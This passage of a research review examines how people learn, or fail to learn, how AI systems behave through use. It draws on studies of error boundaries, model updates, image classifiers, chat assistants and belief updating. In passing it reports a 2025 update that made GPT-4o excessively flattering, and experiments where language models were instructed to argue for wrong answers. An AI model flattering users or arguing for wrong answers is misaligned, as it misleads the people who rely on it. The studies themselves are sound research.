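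The best evidence that correcting a system helps people understand it comes from a study by Hitron and colleagues, in which children learned what makes a good training set only if they both labelled gestures and tested the recogniser. This is knowledge about how a system responds to teaching, so people would plausibly need to see some teaching and its results to work it out for themselves. But the children might have learned as much by watching someone else train and test the recogniser, or by hearing an explanation, and the study included neither condition.

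The claim that the loop is sufficient has less support. Five days with AuPair's controls did not significantly change its users' scores, and the more active users tended to improve more only if they had received the extra instruction. The loop may not have been complete for them, because they could not tell what their corrections had done. That explanation fits less well for the people who labelled messages for EluciDebug's classifier. Their system responded to labels and they could look at its new predictions, but they still identified few of the less obvious words and almost never mentioned folder sizes.

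A defender of the loop could reply that one label among more than a thousand messages changes too little for anyone to notice, and that users must be able to connect each change with the correction that caused it. That condition is reasonable, and the Wekinator and Crayons both met it, but it greatly weakens the claim that correcting a system makes people understand it. If people learn from corrections only when the results are quick, visible and easy to trace to a cause, those features may matter more than the corrections, as they seem to have done for the cartpole players.

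## What must a system be like for its behaviour to be learned from use?

People can learn how a system behaves from quick, visible results only if its behaviour follows a pattern they can find. A musician can try a hundred gestures in ten minutes, but if the ones her model gets wrong have nothing in common that she can see or feel, the next mistake will surprise her as much as the first. What people learn from use should therefore depend on how simple a system's patterns are, how consistently they hold and how long they stay the same. Researchers can test this by building artificial systems with and without these properties and comparing what people learn.

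### A machine with designed mistakes

Bansal, Nushi and colleagues (2019), in *Beyond Accuracy*, did this with a game set on an assembly line. Objects of various colours, shapes and sizes arrive one at a time, and an AI system named Marvin recommends whether to call each one defective. The player can accept the recommendation, which earns 4 cents if Marvin is right and costs 16 cents if it is wrong, or press a "compute" button, which gives the right answer but earns nothing. The researchers decided at random which objects were defective, so players could not learn to judge the objects themselves, and the only useful thing to learn was Marvin's error boundary.

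If Marvin is right 80% of the time, a player who accepts everything earns an average of 0.8 × 4 − 0.2 × 16 = 0 cents per object, no more than one who always computes. To make money, she has to work out which objects Marvin gets wrong.

Bansal and colleagues counted a boundary as simple if they could describe it with few conditions. The table shows two boundaries for objects with three features: an easy one, where Marvin is wrong about red squares, and a hard one, where it is wrong about red squares and small circles.

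| Object | Easy boundary | Hard boundary |
|---|---|---|
| Large red square | Wrong | Wrong |
| Small red square | Wrong | Wrong |
| Large red circle | Right | Right |
| Small red circle | Right | Wrong |
| Large blue square | Right | Right |
| Small blue square | Right | Right |
| Large blue circle | Right | Right |
| Small blue circle | Right | Wrong |

A player facing the easy boundary can ignore size. With the hard one, colour matters only for squares and size only for circles, so a player who has learned how the system treats red squares will still lose money on the small circles. Players scored higher with boundaries like the easy one.

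Scores also generally fell when objects had more visible features. One reason may be that more features allow more possible boundaries. If each feature has two values, three features allow 12 boundaries of the "red and square" type (three pairs of features, with four combinations of values per pair), and five features allow 40. The number of boundaries that join two such combinations rises from at most 66 to at most 780.

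Adding a condition to a single combination, so that Marvin is wrong only about small red squares, raised scores instead. Bansal and colleagues attribute this to the errors becoming more specific. Yet *A Case for Backward Compatibility for Human-AI Teams* (Bansal, Nushi and colleagues, 2019) reports that players find boundaries with fewer conditions easier to learn. Both findings can be true because a score reflects Marvin's mistakes as well as the player's knowledge. Small red squares are normally rarer than red squares, so a player who never works out the narrower boundary may still lose less money.

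One player's record shows how gradual this learning can be. Marvin was wrong about all small circles. After an expensive mistake, the player stopped accepting its advice on small red circles but kept losing money on small blue ones. She learned to reject the advice on those too, then made a mistake on another red one. She began to treat all small circles alike only after that. Most of her wrong decisions came in the first 45 rounds.

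Players could not correct Marvin. They learned its error boundary from outcome feedback, without finding out how it reached its recommendations. The average scores probably make this learning look more reliable than it was, because the researchers excluded the lowest-scoring quarter of players to filter out careless responses.

### When mistakes are partly random

In those games, Marvin was always wrong inside the boundary and always right outside it. Bansal and colleagues then made its mistakes less regular. In two versions, Marvin was always right outside the boundary but wrong about only 85% or 70% of the objects inside it. The share of players who made the best choice still rose over time towards 100%. However, the 70% version had more rounds in which fewer than half of the players accepted Marvin's advice even though it was right.

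In another version, Marvin was wrong about 85% of the objects inside the boundary and 15% of those outside it, and the share of players who made the best choice stayed close to 50%.

Mistakes outside the boundary make the pattern much harder to see. If Marvin errs only inside the boundary, every mistake is an example of the pattern. But suppose the boundary is "red squares", a quarter of all objects are red squares, and Marvin is wrong about 85% of them and 15% of everything else. Mistakes about red squares then occur in 0.25 × 0.85 ≈ 21% of rounds and mistakes about other objects in 0.75 × 0.15 ≈ 11%, so about one mistake in three is misleading.

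The payments may have added to the difficulty. Accepting Marvin's advice outside the boundary now earned 0.85 × 4 − 0.15 × 16 = 1 cent on average, compared with 4 cents when that advice was always right. A player who gave up and computed everything lost little, so some of the poor results may reflect caution rather than ignorance of the boundary.

### Predicting a real image classifier

Nobody designs the mistakes of a real classifier, and they may have no short description. In *Mental Models of AI-Based Systems*, Bos, Glasgow and colleagues (2019) asked people to predict an image classifier's performance and found that the participants did not learn to do so over several trials.

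Some of the same researchers then gave people more information. *Won't You See My Neighbor?* (Glasgow, Kopecky and colleagues, 2022) used a classifier that decided whether a picture was about baseball. The classifier turned each picture into 4,096 numbers and passed them to a random forest, a method that combines the answers of many decision trees. The 149 participants saw 60 pictures in three blocks of 20. For each picture, they predicted the classifier's answer and then saw it. In the last two blocks, one group also saw each picture's four "neighbours", the pictures closest to it on a map based on the classifier's numbers. The table shows the average number of correct predictions out of 20.

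| | First block | Second block | Third block |
|---|---|---|---|
| Picture only throughout | 12.0 | 13.4 | 12.8 |
| Neighbours in the last two blocks | 12.3 | 13.9 | 14.3 |

The classifier was more than 90% accurate overall, but the researchers chose the pictures so that it got 14 right in each block. Participants could nearly always tell whether a picture was about baseball, so they could have scored about 14 by always predicting that the classifier would be right. The group without neighbours never did as well as that, and the group with neighbours narrowly beat it in the last block.

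The neighbours helped people predict the classifier's answers, but perhaps because people read the answers off the neighbours rather than forming a better mental model. Consistent with this, people predicted better when more of the neighbours matched the classifier's answer. A final block without neighbours could have shown whether they had learned anything they could use unaided. The neighbours also made people worse at the task itself, which was to say whether a picture was about baseball. Their accuracy fell from 98.9% in the first block to 92.4% and 93.4% in the next two, while the other group's stayed at about 98%.

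Some participants revised their ideas. One of the more successful ones had expected bats and gloves to matter most but later decided that the field and the players' uniforms were more important. A less successful one wrote that only "my confusion" had changed during the experiment.

### A study that credits feedback

Another experiment with pictures had a much more encouraging result. Tejeda Lemus, Kumar and Steyvers (2022), in *An Empirical Investigation of Reliance on AI-Assistance in a Noisy-Image Classification Task*, asked 132 people to sort 256 distorted photographs into 16 categories, such as bears and ovens. For 192 of the photographs, people could see an AI classifier's suggestions, which were shaded a darker green when the classifier was more confident. After each answer, they saw the correct category.

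People did better with the classifier's help, even when it was less accurate than they were. Their results came close to the best possible, which the researchers calculated by counting a photograph as correct if either the person or the classifier could get it right.

Tejeda Lemus and colleagues partly credit feedback, arguing that it allowed people to build good mental models of the classifier. They also mention people's skill at recognising everyday objects and the requirement that everyone rate their own confidence. But all the participants got feedback, so the experiment cannot show how much difference it made. The researchers also inferred the mental models from people's performance rather than testing them directly. Someone who knew nothing about the classifier's error boundary could have done well by relying on her own judgement when a photograph was clear and on the dark green suggestions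 when it was not.

### Why the results differ

Marvin's players and the people who studied baseball pictures both got feedback after every case, so feedback alone cannot explain why the players learned so much more. The number of mistakes they saw is not a good explanation either. If Marvin is wrong 20% of the time, it makes about 15 mistakes in 75 rounds, and the baseball classifier made 18 in 60 pictures.

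A more likely explanation is that Marvin's players could see the features that defined its mistakes. They only had to find the right combination of colour, shape and size. The baseball classifier's mistakes depended on 4,096 numbers that do not match anything a person would look for. Bansal and colleagues point out that when a model and a person use different features, cases that differ for the model can look the same to the person. So a classifier's mistakes may seem random to someone watching, even if it always gives the same answer for the same picture.

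The people sorting distorted photographs could often see that the classifier's suggestion was wrong, so they did not have to predict its mistakes from a theory about it. The confidence it displayed gave them a further clue.

These results fit together if feedback teaches people an error boundary only when they can see the features that define it. None of the experiments tested this by making a real classifier's features easier to see while keeping everything else the same. Showing people the neighbours came closest to such a test, but it also gave them a shortcut to the answer.

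### Updates that break what people have learned

Even a simple and consistent pattern is useful only while it lasts. Bansal and colleagues give the example of a doctor who uses an AI system to predict which patients will soon be back in hospital. The system is 95% accurate, and after a year she knows she can trust it on elderly patients. Its developer then replaces it with a version that is 98% accurate but makes mistakes about elderly patients. The doctor does not know this, so she may make wrong decisions about patients whom the old version would have judged correctly.

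The researchers measure how well an update preserves what users could rely on with a compatibility score:

compatibility = cases both versions get right / cases the old version gets right

A score of 1 means that the update introduces no new mistakes. Suppose the doctor sees 1,000 patients, and the old version is right about 950 of them and the new version about 980. If all 20 of the new version's mistakes are about elderly patients whom the old version judged correctly, both versions are right about 930 patients, and the score is 930/950, or about 0.98. That is close to 1, but the doctor has stopped checking the advice for all 20 of those patients.

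Bansal and colleagues also define an update as compatible with a particular user's mental model if the new version is right in every case where the user trusted the old version and the old version was right. The doctor's update fails this test for all 20 patients.

In the assembly-line game, the researchers updated Marvin halfway through 150 rounds, raising its accuracy from 80% to 85%. For some players, the update only removed mistakes. If Marvin had been wrong about blue squares, for example, it might now be wrong only about small blue squares. These players scored higher than players whose Marvin never changed. For others, the update introduced mistakes about objects that Marvin had previously got right. They scored lower than players whose Marvin never changed, even though their Marvin was now more accurate. They had to learn a new boundary, and their scores levelled off again once they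 had.

Ordinary training methods do not prevent this problem. The researchers trained pairs of models to predict reoffending, deaths in hospital and unpaid loans, with 200 examples for the first model in each pair and 5,000 for the second. The second model always performed better, but the compatibility scores were only 0.40 to 0.76. At 0.40, the second model made mistakes on 60% of the cases that the first had got right.

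Developers can make updates more compatible by penalising new mistakes during training:

total loss = ordinary loss + λ × loss on cases the old model got right

Training minimises the total loss, and a larger λ gives more weight to avoiding new mistakes. Bansal and colleagues found that they could often increase compatibility somewhat with little loss of accuracy, but that high compatibility could reduce accuracy much more.

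### When every correction is an update

Marvin changed once, and the players did not cause the change. In interactive machine learning, users change the system themselves, sometimes every few seconds, and each correction can alter behaviour they have already learned.

Suppose Maria's spam filter gives words points and sends a message to junk if its total is more than 4. A shop's advertisement contains "discount" (3 points) and "delivery" (1 point), so it reaches her inbox. She marks it as spam, and the filter adds a point to each word. The next such advertisement scores 6 and goes to junk, as she wanted. But a courier's message containing "parcel" (3 points) and "delivery" used to score 4 and now scores 5, so it also goes to junk. Maria's belief that the courier's messages reach her inbox was true until she marked the advertisement as spam. She will not find out that this has changed unless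 she looks in the junk folder or misses a parcel.

The same thing happened in the Crayons example, when correcting the hand made the classifier label some of the background as skin. But the designer could see the whole picture, so the new mistakes were as obvious as the improvement. With a spam filter or a music recommender, the user sees a new mistake only when a relevant message arrives or song comes up. By then, the user may have made several more corrections and be unable to tell which one caused it.

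Some studies avoid this difficulty by keeping the system fixed. Tullio and colleagues froze the models behind their door displays, and the cartpole players never changed the agent they were steering, so neither study can show how well people keep up with a system that is learning from them.

A system's decisions may change after every correction, but the way it learns usually stays the same, so this may be the most durable thing people can learn from correcting it. The musicians who discovered that clear and balanced examples worked best could use this knowledge after any number of retrainings, as could the children who realised that a gesture recogniser needs examples of other movements. How a system learns is harder to work out when the effect of an example depends on what came before it, as it did with the sketch recogniser.

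Corrections can also make a system easier to predict by bringing its behaviour closer to what the user would do. This probably happened with Gu and colleagues' simulated robot. Similarly, a listener who corrects a music recommender towards her own taste may find its choices easier to predict without learning how it makes them.

### Open-ended requests to chat assistants

Marvin's players could describe every object with a few features, but people can ask a chat assistant for almost anything in any words. They can therefore try only a tiny part of what it might do, and they may stop trying new things quite early. In *Priming, Path-dependence, and Plasticity*, Zhu, Rzeszotarski and Mimno (2026) analysed about 140,000 conversations between 7,955 users and OpenAI's GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 models, from April 2023 to May 2024. They separated what users asked for from how users worded it.

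Users settled into habitual wording within a few conversations, and the phrases they used early were much more likely to recur later. Those who varied their wording more at the start kept using the service longer, although they may have been more interested to begin with. The logs cannot show what users understood. A person may stick with the same wording because she has learned what works, or because it worked well enough the first time and she never tried anything else.

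Some of the mistakes language models make fit a simple description. Stringham, Hashemi Chaleshtori and colleagues (2025), in *Teaching People LLM's Errors and Getting it Right*, looked for such patterns in answers to 4,900 school maths problems labelled by skill, with 49 skills in all. They considered a skill worth warning users about if the model got at least a third of its problems wrong. GPT-3.5-turbo, from 2023, had five such skills, which accounted for 37.6% of its mistakes. GPT-4o, from 2024, had one, which accounted for 11.2%. Someone who learned not to give GPT-4o problems involving that skill would still encounter nearly 89% of its mistakes on this set.

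Telling people about the patterns helped them anticipate a model's mistakes, but it did not make the people and the model more accurate together. Stringham and colleagues suggest this is because a person may know that a model is likely to be wrong about a problem but be unable to solve it herself. Because the researchers supplied the patterns, their result does not show that people would discover them through use.

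People may learn where a tool fails even if the pattern is not what they expected. Anthis, Cha and colleagues (2026), in *Effects of Generative AI Errors on User Reliance Across Task Difficulty*, showed 577 people ten attempts by an AI tool to draw diagrams. The tool failed on one, three or five of them, either the simplest diagrams or the most complex. People then bid to use the tool. Their average bid was 27 cents after one failure and 21 cents after five. Failures on simple diagrams did not reduce bids significantly more than failures on complex ones.

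Anthis and colleagues propose that people's reliance on a tool depends partly on how clearly they can see where it fails, as well as on whether it fails where they expect. They did not vary this clarity in the experiment. The bids measured how much people wanted to use the tool, which is a poor guide to how well they could predict its behaviour.

An application can make a language model easier to learn by limiting what people do with it. Users of Long and colleagues' science-writing tool learned to anticipate its output, but the tool did one job and led them through it in steps.

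### A writing assistant with random errors

Limiting the task does not help people learn how a system behaves if its mistakes are random. In *From Use to Oversight*, Rismani, Blodgett and colleagues (2026) gave 48 people up to 20 minutes to write a cover letter with an assistant that suggested sentences. Half first watched a four-minute video about how to use it, and the others watched a nine-minute video that also explained how it produced its suggestions. The researchers had programmed the assistant to add a grammar or spelling mistake to two of every five suggestions, chosen at random.

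People who watched the longer video did better on questions about how the assistant worked, but their letters contained more errors for their length and they accepted more of the faulty suggestions. Rismani and colleagues think that understanding the system better may have led people to trust it too much. The finding is fragile, though. In a pilot with eight people, those who watched the longer video accepted a smaller proportion of faulty suggestions. In the main study, only 42% of the longer-video group were native English speakers, compared with 67% of the other group, although native language had no significant effect on how many faulty suggestions people accepted.

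Structural understanding had little chance to help in this experiment. The longer video explained how a language model generated suggestions and how the assistant filtered them, but the faults came from a separate step that the researchers had added. Knowing how suggestions were generated and filtered could not help anyone predict which ones would be faulty. All the participants noticed from use that the assistant made mistakes, but they still had to read every suggestion carefully to act on that knowledge.

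### Models that change without notice

Chat assistants can give different answers to the same question, which makes it hard to notice when the system itself has changed. *Robustness of Chatbot LLM Judgments of Presidential Actions and Hypothetical Reforms* (2026) put the same questions to several chatbots twice a day. The answers varied from day to day, but some shifts lasted longer. Claude Sonnet 5 gave a different training cutoff date on several days, and its answers changed on exactly those days. Mistral's answers changed when the company altered its chat interface, and stayed different for the rest of the month. Claude Opus 5 gave markedly more neutral answers on five days in the week before its successor was released.

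The researchers could detect these shifts because they had asked the same questions every day. An ordinary user has no such record, so when she gets an unusual answer, she cannot tell whether it came from chance, her wording or a change in the system. She would need to revise her mental model differently in each case.

Companies also replace models while keeping the product's name and appearance. *Disrupted Companionship* (2026) describes four cases in which a company changed the model behind an AI companion that users could still access as before. In April 2025, for example, an update made GPT-4o excessively flattering, and OpenAI reversed it. *Engagement-Optimized Care* (2026) points out that users typically have no say in such updates and no record of what changed.

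People respond to changes they know about. Many of the Reddit users studied in *Expectation, Backlash, Recovery, and Excitement* (2026) treated new releases as changes to a familiar system that affected its reliability and their trust in it. In Zhu and colleagues' logs, users who moved from GPT-3.5 to GPT-4 started varying their wording again. They had chosen the new model, so they had an obvious reason to explore. A user whose model changes without notice has no such cue and may keep relying on habits that no longer work.

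### Corrections that last for one conversation

Corrections to a chat assistant can also disappear. When a user writes "please use British spelling", the program usually adds the request to the text it passes to the model before each reply, without changing the model itself. The user sees her correction take effect in the next reply, within seconds. But American spelling may return in a new conversation unless a memory feature has saved her request.

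Within the first conversation, she corrects the assistant and sees the effect as quickly and clearly as she would in Crayons. She could reasonably conclude that she has taught the assistant something lasting. To find out how long a correction lasts, she would have to make the same kind of request in a new conversation without repeating the correction, and repeat the test whenever the memory feature changed.

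Longer studies of chat assistants have mostly recorded how people's habits and opinions change, which is not enough to show whether people learn how the assistants behave. In *From Momentary Emotion Inference to Sustained Emotion Support* (2026), people used an emotional-support agent for 14 days. Their opening messages got about 3.4% shorter each day, or roughly a third shorter by the end, while their ratings of the agent's helpfulness rose slightly. The researchers link the shorter messages to people's growing familiarity with the agent's responses. They also examined how personal the agent seemed depending on whether corrections persisted from one session to the next, but this does not test whether users could predict which corrections would persist.

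In *Tailored to you* (2026), people in every condition rated a chatbot more competent and useful over successive sessions. Such ratings do not show that people understood the system better, and neither does the growing confidence of AuPair's basic-tutorial group.

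## Why do mistaken ideas about a system survive repeated use?

People can keep a mistaken idea about a system even when it behaves consistently and they see it every working day. One office worker who walked past the interruptibility displays believed throughout the study that the manager set the colour by hand. Such beliefs survive partly because of how people interpret what they see. They may also survive because people lack the evidence that would prove them wrong, or have no reason to look for it.

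### Fitting new events into an old model

Operators of automated plants, such as nuclear power stations, cannot keep track of every reading. The psychologist Neville Moray, in *Mental Workload, Mental Models, and Supervisory Control*, describes how they simplify. An operator might start with separate flows and pressures, learn to think of them together as a pump, and later think of several pumps as a cooling system. This lets her judge the state of the plant from a few readings. But to find a fault, she has to work back from "the cooling system" to a particular part, and her simplified model may lead her to the wrong one.

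Tullio and colleagues summarise another part of Moray's theory, which he called "cognitive lockup". A person's model of a system can become so ingrained that she explains a fault by fitting it into the model instead of rethinking the model. This is especially likely if long experience of the system has made her confident.

Maria's belief that her spam filter keeps a list of blocked senders could survive in this way. When the shop's order confirmation reaches her inbox, she might decide that the shop sends confirmations from a different address. If a friend's message goes to junk, she might suppose that she once blocked the friend by accident. Each explanation is reasonable, but if she can always find another, no message will show her that her belief is wrong.

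If Moray is right, more use could strengthen a mistaken model, and teaching people the theory behind a system may not help either. An operator asked why the steam temperature rose might say that someone turned a control clockwise, while an engineer might say that the neutron flux increased. Moray thinks people probably hold these two kinds of knowledge in separate mental models, so theory does little for operators who already have a strong model from experience unless their training connects the two. He offers this to explain a known difficulty in teaching people to find faults, but does not report an experiment that tests it.

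Tullio and colleagues suspect that the displays in their study gave the office workers too little information. They doubt that cognitive lockup explains what happened, because Moray's theory is about experts and several of the workers were unsure of their own explanations.

Explanations can also weaken people's confidence in a system without necessarily improving their mental models of it. In *I had a solid theory before but it's falling apart*, Springer and Whittaker (2018) studied a program that estimated from people's writing how positive they felt. One version showed only the overall estimate, and the other also coloured each word according to the mood the program associated with it. The colours helped people who had no clear idea of how the program worked, but people who already had a coherent theory tended to fixate on the flaws the colours revealed and lost confidence in the program.

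Their loss of confidence may have been justified, since the program's estimates were off by about 16 points on average on a 100-point scale. But the finding concerns how accurate people thought the program was, so it does not show that anyone replaced a mistaken theory with a sounder one.

### Meeting a system's strengths or weaknesses first

If people interpret later events to fit their early idea of a system, their first experiences with it should have a lasting effect. Nourani, Roy and colleagues (2022), in *On the Importance of User Backgrounds and Impressions*, tested this with 110 students and a program that searched cooking videos. The students had to check whether kitchen staff were following rules such as "Carrots are only cut on rectangular cutting boards". They searched for an action, an object and a location, and the program sorted 30 videos by whether they matched.

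Four of the rules involved things the program recognised well, such as carrots, and four involved things it recognised badly, such as pineapples. About half of the students started with the rules about things it recognised well, and the rest started with the other four. About half of each group also saw explanations, which showed the parts of a video the program had relied on, what it had detected there and how confident it was.

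Afterwards, the students estimated how accurately the program detected various items. Those who had seen its weaknesses first significantly underestimated its accuracy on the items it recognised well, compared with those who had seen its strengths first, and were less confident in their estimates. Everyone had checked the same rules by then, so the order alone seems to have affected their opinions. However, the students chose their own searches and did not all see exactly the same results.

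Students who saw the program's weaknesses first made fewer mistakes about whether the staff were following the rules, probably because they relied more on their own judgement. But their estimates for the items the program recognised badly were no more accurate than the other group's.

The explanations did not remove the effect of order or help students predict whether the program would match particular video frames to a search. Students got about 60% of these predictions right with or without explanations, compared with the 50% expected from guessing. But those who had seen explanations were significantly more confident in their predictions.

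AuPair's extra tutorial, by contrast, had a lasting benefit, perhaps because it described how the whole system worked, while the cooking program explained one result at a time. The AuPair users also had their tutorial before they had much chance to form their own theory, so their results do not show that a short explanation can correct a mistaken model someone already holds. The cooking task took only about 20 minutes, so it is unclear how long a bad first impression would last.

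### Reports that do not move

Some people may not revise their beliefs at all when they get new evidence. *The Belief Update Gate* (Biswas, Erlei and Gadiraju, 2026) reanalysed an experiment in which 240 people worked with AI assistance on grammar, travel planning and questions about pictures. Each person completed ten trials of each kind, making 7,200 in all. On every trial, they saw the AI's answer, decided whether to use it and found out whether it was correct. They then rated from 0 to 100 how likely the AI was to be right in future.

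After 67.3% of the trials, the report was exactly the same as before. To judge how far the reports should have moved, the researchers used a standard rule for learning from successes and failures:

new belief = (S × starting belief + number of correct answers) / (S + total number of answers)

S is the strength of the starting belief, measured as the number of earlier cases it is worth. Where they could, the researchers estimated it by asking people beforehand what they would believe after one correct or one incorrect answer. If someone starts at 70% with an S of 10 and the AI gets its first answer wrong, the belief should fall to (10 × 0.7 + 0) / 11, or about 64%.

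The updating slope compares the actual changes in reports with the changes required by this rule. A slope of 1 would mean that reports moved as far as they should, and a slope of 0 would mean that they did not respond to the evidence. The overall slope was 0.494, so reports moved about half as far as they should have under the rule. Among the reports that moved at all, the slope was 0.949, so they moved almost the full distance.

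The overall figure therefore does not mean that people typically moved halfway. If one person drops by six points and another does not change, the average drop is three, although neither dropped by three. But 0.949 leaves out every case in which the report stayed the same, so it is not the rate at which people learn.

Biswas and colleagues also warn that people's beliefs may change even when their reports don't. People may round their estimates, ignore small changes or get tired of adjusting a slider. Repeating the same estimate can even be sensible. If the person who started at 70% had an S of 100, one wrong answer should lower her belief by only 0.7 points.

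But this cannot easily explain why some people's reports never changed in 30 trials. These people started about as far from the AI's true accuracy as everyone else, with an average error of 29.5 points compared with 30.5. By the end of a task, the others had reduced their average error to 21.1 points, while theirs was still 29.5. The AI's results were equally surprising, on average, to both groups.

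More experience went with more accurate reports for some people but not for others. People also became slightly less likely to change their reports as a task went on, changing them after 36–37% of the first three trials and roughly 29–33% of the later ones. Surprising results made a change more likely, but nobody varied whether the AI's errors came early or late. Biswas and colleagues suggest giving people running totals of the AI's results or prompting them to reflect, though neither they nor the original experimenters tested these ideas.

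The reports also covered only how often people thought the AI was right, not how they thought it reached its answers.

### Expecting machines to find the same things hard

People often interpret a system's successes and failures as they would another person's. In *Cognitive Anthropomorphism of AI*, Mueller (2020) gave the name "cognitive anthropomorphism" to the expectation that AI will work like human intelligence. In his example, a person can usually tell that a blurred figure is a human being even when the face is unrecognisable, but blurring could badly impair the image classifiers of the time.

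Another of his examples concerns classifiers trained on a widely used set of 1,000 categories. The set included more than 100 kinds of dog but no general category "dog", so a classifier shown an unfamiliar dog could not answer "dog" and had to name a breed. Someone who sees the answer "Chesapeake Bay Retriever" may mistakenly conclude that the classifier knows a lot about dogs, because a person who gave that answer probably would.

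Mueller's article is a commentary, but experiments have since supported the general idea. *Human Misperception of Generative-AI Alignment* (2025) summarises two from 2024. Dreyfuss and Raux found that people judged how difficult tasks were for a language model by how difficult they are for humans, even though this standard did not apply to the model. Vafa and colleagues asked people to predict how well a human or a language model would do one task from its performance on another. People predicted well for humans but poorly for language models.

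Judging a system as if it were a person could preserve mistaken ideas about it, because this habit affects what people conclude from each new result. Suppose an assistant answers a hard question correctly. A user who judges it this way will expect it to answer easier ones correctly too, and may stop checking those answers. She would then miss the errors that could show her she was wrong.

People may keep a mistaken idea even after seeing evidence against it. According to *Capturing Humans' Mental Models of AI* (2023), participants expected an AI agent's different abilities to be correlated, and continued to expect this after seeing evidence that they were not. They were particularly poor at distinguishing what an agent did well from what it did badly.

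However, people judge AI only partly by human standards of difficulty. In *How humans evaluate AI systems for person detection in automatic train operation* (2025), people rated an AI system that was supposed to highlight everyone near a railway track. Missing a person who was barely visible lowered its rating by about 30 points. Missing someone a human would easily have seen lowered it by about 12 more, so most of the penalty was for missing a person at all. People bidding for the diagram-drawing tool similarly did not penalize it significantly more for failing on simple diagrams.

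Mueller proposes training people on cases near the boundary between what a system can and cannot do, especially cases where it behaves in ways people would not expect. He does not test this. The closest evidence comes from the study in which people were told which kinds of maths problem a language model tended to get wrong. It suggests that a short explanation can improve people's expectations if it is about where a system fails. Researchers have not yet shown that such an explanation changes the underlying assumption that what is hard for people is also hard for machines.

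### Judging a system by whether it agrees

People can correct a mistaken idea only if they find out when the system is wrong. Lu and Yin (2021), in *Human Reliance on Machine Learning Models When Performance Feedback is Limited*, studied what people do without this information. Participants guessed whether someone would want to see their speed date again, saw a model's prediction and then gave a final answer.

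For the first 20 dates, the researchers chose ones that people tend to judge confidently and in the same way. Depending on the group, the model agreed with the usual answer on 40%, 70% or all of these dates. Participants never found out which predictions were right. On ten further dates, how often the model had agreed with the usual answer earlier significantly affected how much people relied on it.

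Agreement can be a useful guide, but only for people who are usually right themselves. Suppose a person and a model answer yes-or-no questions, and their mistakes are unrelated. If the person is right with probability h and the model with probability m, they agree when both are right or both are wrong:

probability of agreement = h × m + (1 − h) × (1 − m)

The table shows how often the person would agree with a good model and with one that is no better than a coin toss.

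| How often the person is right | Agreement with a model that is right 80% of the time | Agreement with a model that is right 50% of the time |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 74% | 50% |
| 50% | 50% | 50% |
| 40% | 44% | 50% |

Someone who is right 90% of the time can identify the better of two models by how often each agrees with her. If she is right only half the time, agreement doesn't help her choose, and if she is right 40% of the time, she will prefer the worse model. The problem is worse if a model shares her mistakes, because it will agree with her most when she is wrong. Lu and Yin warn that people may rely too much on models that share their biases and too little on models that could correct them.

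In a second experiment, Lu and Yin told participants the model's overall accuracy on the first set of dates, which was either 50% or 80%. Participants then relied on the model mostly in line with that figure, and the level of agreement no longer mattered. A single figure was enough to change how much people relied on the model, but they could not use it to work out which predictions to doubt.

An earlier study of advisers, *The role of decision confidence in advice-taking and trust formation* (2018), suggests that people may notice more than they report. Without feedback, the trust they expressed depended on how often an adviser agreed with them, not on the adviser's accuracy. But both agreement and accuracy affected how much the advice changed their confidence in their own answers. Agreement still had some influence when people got feedback.

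Conversations with chat assistants give people more information than a bare prediction does, but this does not seem to replace feedback. In *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?*, Jones, Wong and colleagues (2026) asked people reasoning questions and then had them discuss five of their answers with an adviser, usually a language model. The researchers instructed some of the models to always argue for the right answer and others to always argue for the wrong one.

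When people learned the correct answer after each conversation, they accepted advice from always-right models 67% of the time and from always-wrong models 21% of the time. Without this feedback, the rates were 38% and 48%, so repeated conversations did not teach people which models to trust.

When people got feedback, their reliance on the models tended to start high and fall only when they saw mistakes. In the first experiment, the last question for each of the 123 students was one they had felt unsure about. Even after the always-wrong model had given four wrong answers in a row, 61% of them switched to its answer on this question. Jones and colleagues calculated that about 40% would have switched by chance.

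Feedback taught these students that the model was often wrong and something about how far to trust it, but much less about why it gave the answers it did. They rated the possibility that its errors were unintentional at 5.7 out of 7, and the possibility that someone had instructed it to mislead them at 5.9. Feedback also doesn't always teach people when a system will be wrong, as the attempts to predict image classifiers showed.

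### Stopping when the system is good enough

Often people could get the evidence but have no reason to look for it. John Carroll and Mary Beth Rosson described this problem in *Paradox of the Active User* (1987), a chapter about people learning to use office software. Users wanted to get their work done, so they started at once and spent little time learning for its own sake. Once they had a method that worked, they tended to keep it even when a better one was available. The paradox is that learning more about the software would have saved them time in the long run.

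Carroll and Rosson also observed that people interpret new software through what they already know. For example, someone who thinks of a word processor as a kind of typewriter can start typing immediately but may be slow to discover features that typewriters lack. This resembles cognitive lockup, except that it affects beginners and does not require great confidence.

Mistaken ideas may be more likely to survive when the system learns, because it can improve while its user's understanding stays the same. If a person keeps marking unwanted messages as spam, the filter will probably improve, giving the person less reason to wonder how it works. Moray describes a similar pattern in automated plants, where operators who come to trust a system monitor it less. They are then less likely to notice when their trust is misplaced.

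Continuing to use a system in the same way is unlikely to help people who have stopped exploring. It may just make them more confident, as seems to have happened with AuPair's basic-tutorial group. Giving people the goal of finding the pattern may work better, as it did in Geddes's experiments.

Seeing errors early does not always lead people to test a system more thoroughly. In Nourani and colleagues' study, students who met the program's weaknesses first ran no more searches than the others. Students who saw explanations ran significantly fewer searches for each rule than those who did not, and checked the rules about as accurately. The researchers suggest that the explanations made them more efficient. The explanations may also have made them feel they had seen enough.
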